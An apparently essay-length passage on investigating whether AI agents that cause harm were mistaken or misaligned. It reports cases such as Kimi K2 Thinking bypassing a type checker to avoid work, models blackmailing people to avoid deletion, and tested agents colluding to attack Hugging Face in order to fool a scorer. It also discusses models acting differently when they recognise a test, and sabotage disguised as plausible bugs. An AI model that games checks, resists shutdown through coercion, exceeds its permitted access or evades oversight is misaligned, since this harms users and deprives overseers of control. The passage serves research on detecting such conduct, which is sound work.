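| Bounded computation | Allow more time, or let the planner look further ahead | An agent that computes for longer may also notice that it is in a test |
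| Abstraction | Add the missing distinction and compute the policy again | The new policy may differ in other ways too |
| Inaccurate model of another agent | State what the other party wants or will do | The statement may work as an order |

Abstraction is the hardest source of uncertainty to repair. If a planner has a separate objective, engineers can add a variable for ice, keep the objective and recompute the policy. But if a neural network learned its objective together with everything else, retraining it with information about ice may change what it pursues as well as what it can represent. If its behaviour then changed, engineers could not tell from that alone which of the two was responsible.

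For a language model, the repair is often one sentence in the prompt, like the one that ended the resistance to shutdown by stating which instruction took priority. Such a sentence can give the model an order as well as information. Neutral wording, like that which the investigators used with DeepSeek R1, reduces this problem.

Investigators can also give the suspected defect to an agent whose aims they know. If a car that reliably avoids people hits the pedestrian once its camera has the two-metre error, the error is enough to cause the crash. Repairing the car under investigation tests whether it would have crashed without the error.

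### What persistence and disappearance show

Suppose that in a clean test, 95% of mistaken agents and 5% of agents with a harmful aim stop the conduct after the repair. Two things commonly spoil the test. A mistaken agent may have a second fault that keeps the conduct going, and an agent with a harmful aim may recognise the test and behave well.

| Test | Mistaken agents that stop | Harmful agents that stop | Likelihood ratio if the agent stops | Likelihood ratio if it carries on |
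|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 for a mistake | 19 to 1 for a harmful aim |
| Second faults are common | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 for a mistake | 1.9 to 1 for a harmful aim |
| Harmful agents often recognise the test | 95% | 50% | 1.9 to 1 for a mistake | 10 to 1 for a harmful aim |
| Both problems | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If the behaviour persists after a repair, an investigator should mainly worry that a second fault is causing it, whereas if it disappears, the main worry is that the agent recognised the test. Persistence is also ambiguous because a car that gives pedestrians no weight would carry on after every repair too.

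Even a clean result proves little by itself when harmful aims are rare. If 1 agent in 10,000 has a harmful aim, a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1 raises the probability to only about 0.2%. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that real cases of harmful intent will be especially hard to establish because a reasonable observer starts out sceptical. It recommends gathering several lines of evidence that could not all fail in the same way.

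Repairing faults one at a time can also mislead an investigator. If two faults are each enough to cause the crash, it will still happen when only one is repaired. If a crash needed several faults together, like the one with three delays, an investigator who stops at the first successful repair will blame a single component. It is safer to repair every suspected fault at once, then reintroduce them singly and in combination. Five suspected faults have 32 combinations, so replaying each combination a hundred times takes 3,200 replays.

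### Inferring beliefs and goals together

A judge who cannot rerun the agent can still ask which combination of beliefs and aims best fits its recorded conduct. People seem to make this inference without effort. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built a model of it, known as *Bayesian theory of mind*, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*.

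In one experiment, people watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. The student could see one spot from the start, but a building hid the other. In one animation, he walks past a Korean truck until he can see the hidden spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought a Mexican truck might be behind the building, although none appears.

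The model treats the student as a planner in a POMDP. It calculates how probable his walk would be under each combination of preferences and initial beliefs, then applies Bayes' rule. Its ratings of his desires closely matched the participants' ratings, and its ratings of his beliefs matched somewhat less closely. A version in which he knew where every truck was did worse, since a student who knew about the Lebanese truck would have had no reason to go and look.

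*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out a calculation of this kind. For a goal g, a history of beliefs b and the observed actions a, it amounts to:

P(g, b | a) ∝ Σ start × Π (choice × move × update)

The sum runs over possible histories of states and the product over time steps. *Start* is the prior probability of the goal, the first state and the first belief. At each step, *choice* is the probability that an agent with this goal and these beliefs would take the action observed, *move* is the probability that the action leads to the next state, and *update* is the probability that the agent then holds its next belief. The paper then assumes that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly, which leaves only the goal and the states to infer. This assumption greatly reduces the computation, but a judge who made it after a crash would rule out in advance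 every explanation in which the agent was mistaken.

The driver on the wet road shows what joint inference can and can't do. Suppose 1 car in 10,000 aims at pedestrians and, independently, 1 in 1,000 has a model that reverses the effects of braking and coasting on wet roads. A car coasts twice and hits someone.

| Aim | Model of wet roads | Cars in 10 million | Would coast twice | Probability after the crash |
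|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the pedestrian | Correct | 999 | Yes | 9% |
| Hit the pedestrian | Reversed | 1 | No | 0 |
| Avoid the pedestrian | Correct | 9,989,001 | No | 0 |
| Avoid the pedestrian | Reversed | 9,999 | Yes | 91% |

The car was probably mistaken. But if the reversal occurred in only 1 car in 100,000, the probability of intent would rise from 9% to 91%. The car's conduct rules out two of the four combinations, and the choice between the other two depends on the judge's assumptions about how common each fault is. Armstrong and Mindermann's result predicts this kind of dependence.

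### Learning an agent's mistaken model

The judge can do better by examining how the agent acted when its aim was known. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine use such behaviour to infer what a person wrongly believes about the effects of their actions. They assume that actions which look poor in the real world may be nearly optimal in the world as the person imagines it.

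The method first collects a person's actions on tasks with known goals. It then searches for transition probabilities T̂, the person's *internal model*, under which those actions would have been good choices. The softmax rule allows for random slips. When the person later pursues an unknown goal, the method interprets their actions with T̂ instead of the true probabilities.

The researchers tested the method in simulations and with 12 people, who flew a simulated lunar lander. The computer estimated what each person expected a command to do, then carried out the command that would actually have that effect. With this help, the participants landed successfully more often and crashed less. This improvement is good evidence that the inferred models captured something real about the participants' mistakes, although a correction can be useful without describing a person's beliefs exactly.

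For the driver on the wet road, engineers could run the car on a wet test track, explicitly tasked with avoiding plastic cones. If it coasts into them, its model is probably reversed, and coasting in the crash then suggests it was trying to avoid the pedestrian.

This inference assumes that the agent really had the known goal on the test track, chooses nearly as well as its model allows, and uses the same faulty model in both places. The method tests for errors about what actions do and assumes that the agent sees the state correctly, so it would give a wrong result for an agent that was mistaken about where the pedestrian stood.

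### From reasoning text to experiment

When an agent is a language model, investigators can also read the text in which it reasons before acting. Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda based a procedure on this text in *Model Incrimination*, and now call the field *model forensics*. They practised on six test environments in which models do something worrying, such as taking forbidden shortcuts.

Investigators first read the model's reasoning text to collect possible explanations, without assuming that the text is honest or complete. They then derive a prediction from each explanation and test it by changing the prompt or the environment. Since nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, they look for agreement between independent experiments.

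An investigation should be able to find either that the model made a mistake or that it was misaligned. The essay uses "misaligned" to mean knowingly going against the user's intent. This includes both malice and indifference, so a finding of misalignment doesn't establish whether the model wanted the harm.

It is hard to change only one thing in a prompt. An investigator may remove one mention of a deadline and overlook another, or test two influences separately when either alone can produce the conduct. The essay mentions both problems.

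Changing the stakes can be as informative as making a repair. According to the essay, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheats at puzzles, and instructions do little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappears when the model plays against a human. This suggests that the cheating depends partly on the absence of a human opponent. The researchers would have been more worried if the human opponent had made no difference.

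### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type checker

In the clearest worked case, Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed an automatic check. A user asked the model to improve a software library by installing a *type checker*, a program that looks for inconsistent uses of data. The checker had to run whenever anyone saved a change to the project's history. The model then had to save a small file.

The library already contains many errors, so the checker blocks the file. Kimi can fix them all, which is allowed but laborious, or bypass the checker, which violates its instructions. It bypassed the checker in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and claims that its approach was more proper than the user's.

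The researchers first asked whether Kimi was avoiding the work or had misunderstood the task, and then whether it knew the user would disapprove.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi wants to avoid the work | Fewer errors lead to fewer workarounds | The rate fell smoothly |
| Kimi thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the situation in the third person, it sometimes advises against fixing them | It never did |
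| Kimi knows that the user would disapprove | It chooses a narrower review of its work after a workaround than after an honest fix | It never did |

The first result alone would not rule out a misunderstanding. A model might infer that a user who asks for a small change does not want hundreds of repairs, and it would also be less likely to infer this when there were fewer errors. The third-person question tests for this, because a model with that belief should sometimes express it when asked for advice. Together, the two results are good evidence that Kimi was avoiding effort.

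The test of the third prediction gave Kimi a chance to hide its workaround by choosing a narrow review, which would have missed it, over a broad one, which would have caught it. Kimi showed no preference for the narrow review after cheating, but the researchers note that a model that knew it was doing wrong might not have shown one either. It might have recognised the test, found the choice confusing, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

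These possibilities weaken the evidence considerably. Suppose a knowing model would choose the narrow review after 10% of its workarounds, to hide them, and an unknowing model never would. If 200 runs contain 26 workarounds, the probability that a knowing model would hide none of them is 0.9²⁶, or 6.5%, so finding none favours innocence by 15 to 1. But if there is a 50% chance that a knowing model would never try to hide anything in this test, the probability of finding none rises to 53% and the ratio falls to 1.9 to 1. More runs would not help much, because the same doubt applies to all of them.

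A *positive control* would help more. The researchers could instruct a model to bypass the checker and hide the bypass, then see whether it picks the narrow review. If it doesn't, the test cannot detect concealment. The essay recommends such controls and advises investigators to give little weight to a failed prediction when the test lacks one. That is reasonable for a test this delicate, although an investigator who follows the advice too readily could dismiss every result that counts against a favourite explanation.

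The essay's conclusion is "real laziness, but no substantial evidence of misalignment", with a warning that this could easily be wrong. Kimi may also fit neither category well. If it convinced itself that its approach was better than the user's because its own was less work, it did not clearly know that it was violating the user's intent, but its error was hardly innocent.

### One instruction and the rate of blackmail

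Small parts of a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. In a test that Hopman and colleagues studied, models facing deletion sometimes blackmail a person, which looks like an attempt to survive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that the prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

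The instruction therefore accounted for about four fifths of the blackmail. But removing it did not correct any false belief, so the result does not show that the model was mistaken. The model might have had no wish to survive and read the instruction as a hint that it should protect its goals, or it might have had a weak wish to survive and acted on that wish only because the instruction drew attention to the threat. Removing the instruction would lower the blackmail rate in both cases, and the remaining 18% also needs an explanation.

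The essay cites a second study, by Macar and colleagues, in which sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. This counts against self-preservation as the motive, at least to the extent that it works through the written reasoning. The two findings are more persuasive together because one concerns the prompt and the other the reasoning.

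### Automating the experiments

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this kind of investigation with a system called CHIVE, which they developed in a research programme at Anthropic. It works in four steps:

1. It takes 30 responses from a model to each of a set of prompts.
2. A second model reads them and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, takes new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
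4. An independent AI judge rates how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, the language model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which CHIVE can check directly. A language model wrote the explanations, and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so the researchers rely only on the measured effects of the edits. Even these measurements are rough, with 30 responses per version. A fall from 50% to 37% is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

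Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test three tools that read a model's internal activity, including a sparse autoencoder like the one Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.5 after the invented search results. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other.

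The researchers note that most of their cases were simple, and that the tools may do better with more sophisticated conduct. Anthropic also uses the tools for a different purpose, to detect what a model believed. But a claim about belief usually implies a prediction. Finding that a model thought a bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have gone ahead had it thought the bypass was illegitimate. A more direct test for the invented search results would be to deliver the same reports from a source the model trusts and see whether it passes them on.

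The experiments can also serve as training data. Two models from the Qwen family learned to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. They also became better at predicting whether they would have answered differently without a hint in the prompt, although their training had included no hints. An investigator might eventually use such predictions to choose which replays to run first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

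In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' task was to exploit specified weaknesses in specified programs and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to want information about the automatic scorer more than they wanted answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and were looking for a general method of passing anyway. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

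Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research reached this conclusion over six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. An AI model classified the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
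| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, so the table does not show which mattered most. METR also had no time to check the classifications closely. The agents' actions before the attack are better evidence. For more than a day, most activity on their message board went into projects for fooling the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work. Many agents were also already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which gave them less reason to look for one.

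The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not found in the intended way. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out by a forbidden method. If they had known this, they would probably have had little reason to attack Hugging Face.

But this repair would not have shown that they were innocent. They would still have cheated, in a simpler way, and METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Their false belief explains why the attack seemed useful. A test for an innocent mistake has to correct a belief that would excuse the conduct, such as the belief that the target was simulated or that its owner had agreed.

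METR could not have run such a test on the agents mainly responsible. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. The remaining evidence had other weaknesses. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers. At least 96 transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, although all the fakes METR noticed were small and obvious tests.

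The general conclusion about motive seems sound despite these problems, because the messages, the reasoning and the agents' long preparations all support it. However, we still don't know where the motive came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such conduct, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

### When replay or reasoning fails

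To run a replay, investigators need a copy of the model, the message history and the state of the files at the time. The agent may also have used outside services that have since changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that language models could imitate those services as they were. The models' replies may be wrong in ways that change the agent's behaviour or reveal that it is being tested.

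Testing a repair for rare conduct requires many replays. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. An investigator who started each replay from the beginning would need about 70,000 runs without an incident to be 95% confident that a repair had lowered that rate. Starting shortly before the harmful act, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, is far quicker but leaves out the choices that brought the agent to that point.

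Models can behave worse when they recognise a test. The essay cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models realised they were being tested for a particular bad action and deliberately took it. Another investigation found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats such tests as puzzles or as simulations without consequences. A model may therefore behave either worse or better in a replay than it would in real use.

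The reasoning text has limits as evidence even when a model isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined three language models on four sets of problems and found that each model's final answer settles abruptly, at one point in the text. A reason that appears after that point may only serve to justify a choice the model has already made. An investigator can test a stated reason by removing whatever it refers to and checking whether the choice changes.

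If the text became unreadable, investigators would lose both the model's admissions and a source of explanations they might not think of themselves. The essay argues that even a perfect device for answering yes-or-no questions about a model would not replace the text, because someone would still have to think of the right question. Few people would have guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 had mistaken its search results for an attack.

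A capable agent that intends harm may also act when a mistake would be a plausible explanation. Suppose honest programming agents introduce a certain kind of bug in 20% of difficult tasks and 0.1% of easy ones. If an agent plants such bugs only in difficult tasks, the likelihood ratio in favour of sabotage from any one bug is at most 5 to 1. If it raises the bug rate in those tasks from 20% to only 30%, then 30 bugs in 100 difficult tasks give a ratio of 17 to 1.

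Correcting the agent's information may not help here, since its apparent mistake was not due to missing information. The essay suggests looking for patterns across many cases, such as whether the conduct varies with difficulty, supervision or the agent's interest. Investigators could keep the task's difficulty constant and vary how closely anyone appears to check the work. An honest agent might take more care under supervision, so a difference would not prove sabotage. But difficulty would not easily explain bugs that become common only when nobody seems to be checking.

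Researchers can test how well such methods work by building cases with a known answer. In the essay's experiment, an agent has to repay a friend. One version has secret instructions to send the money to an account whose address differs from the friend's by a single letter. The other version repays the friend, and the researchers then change that letter everywhere in its records. Both transcripts end with a payment to the same wrong account, but a sound method should incriminate only the first agent.
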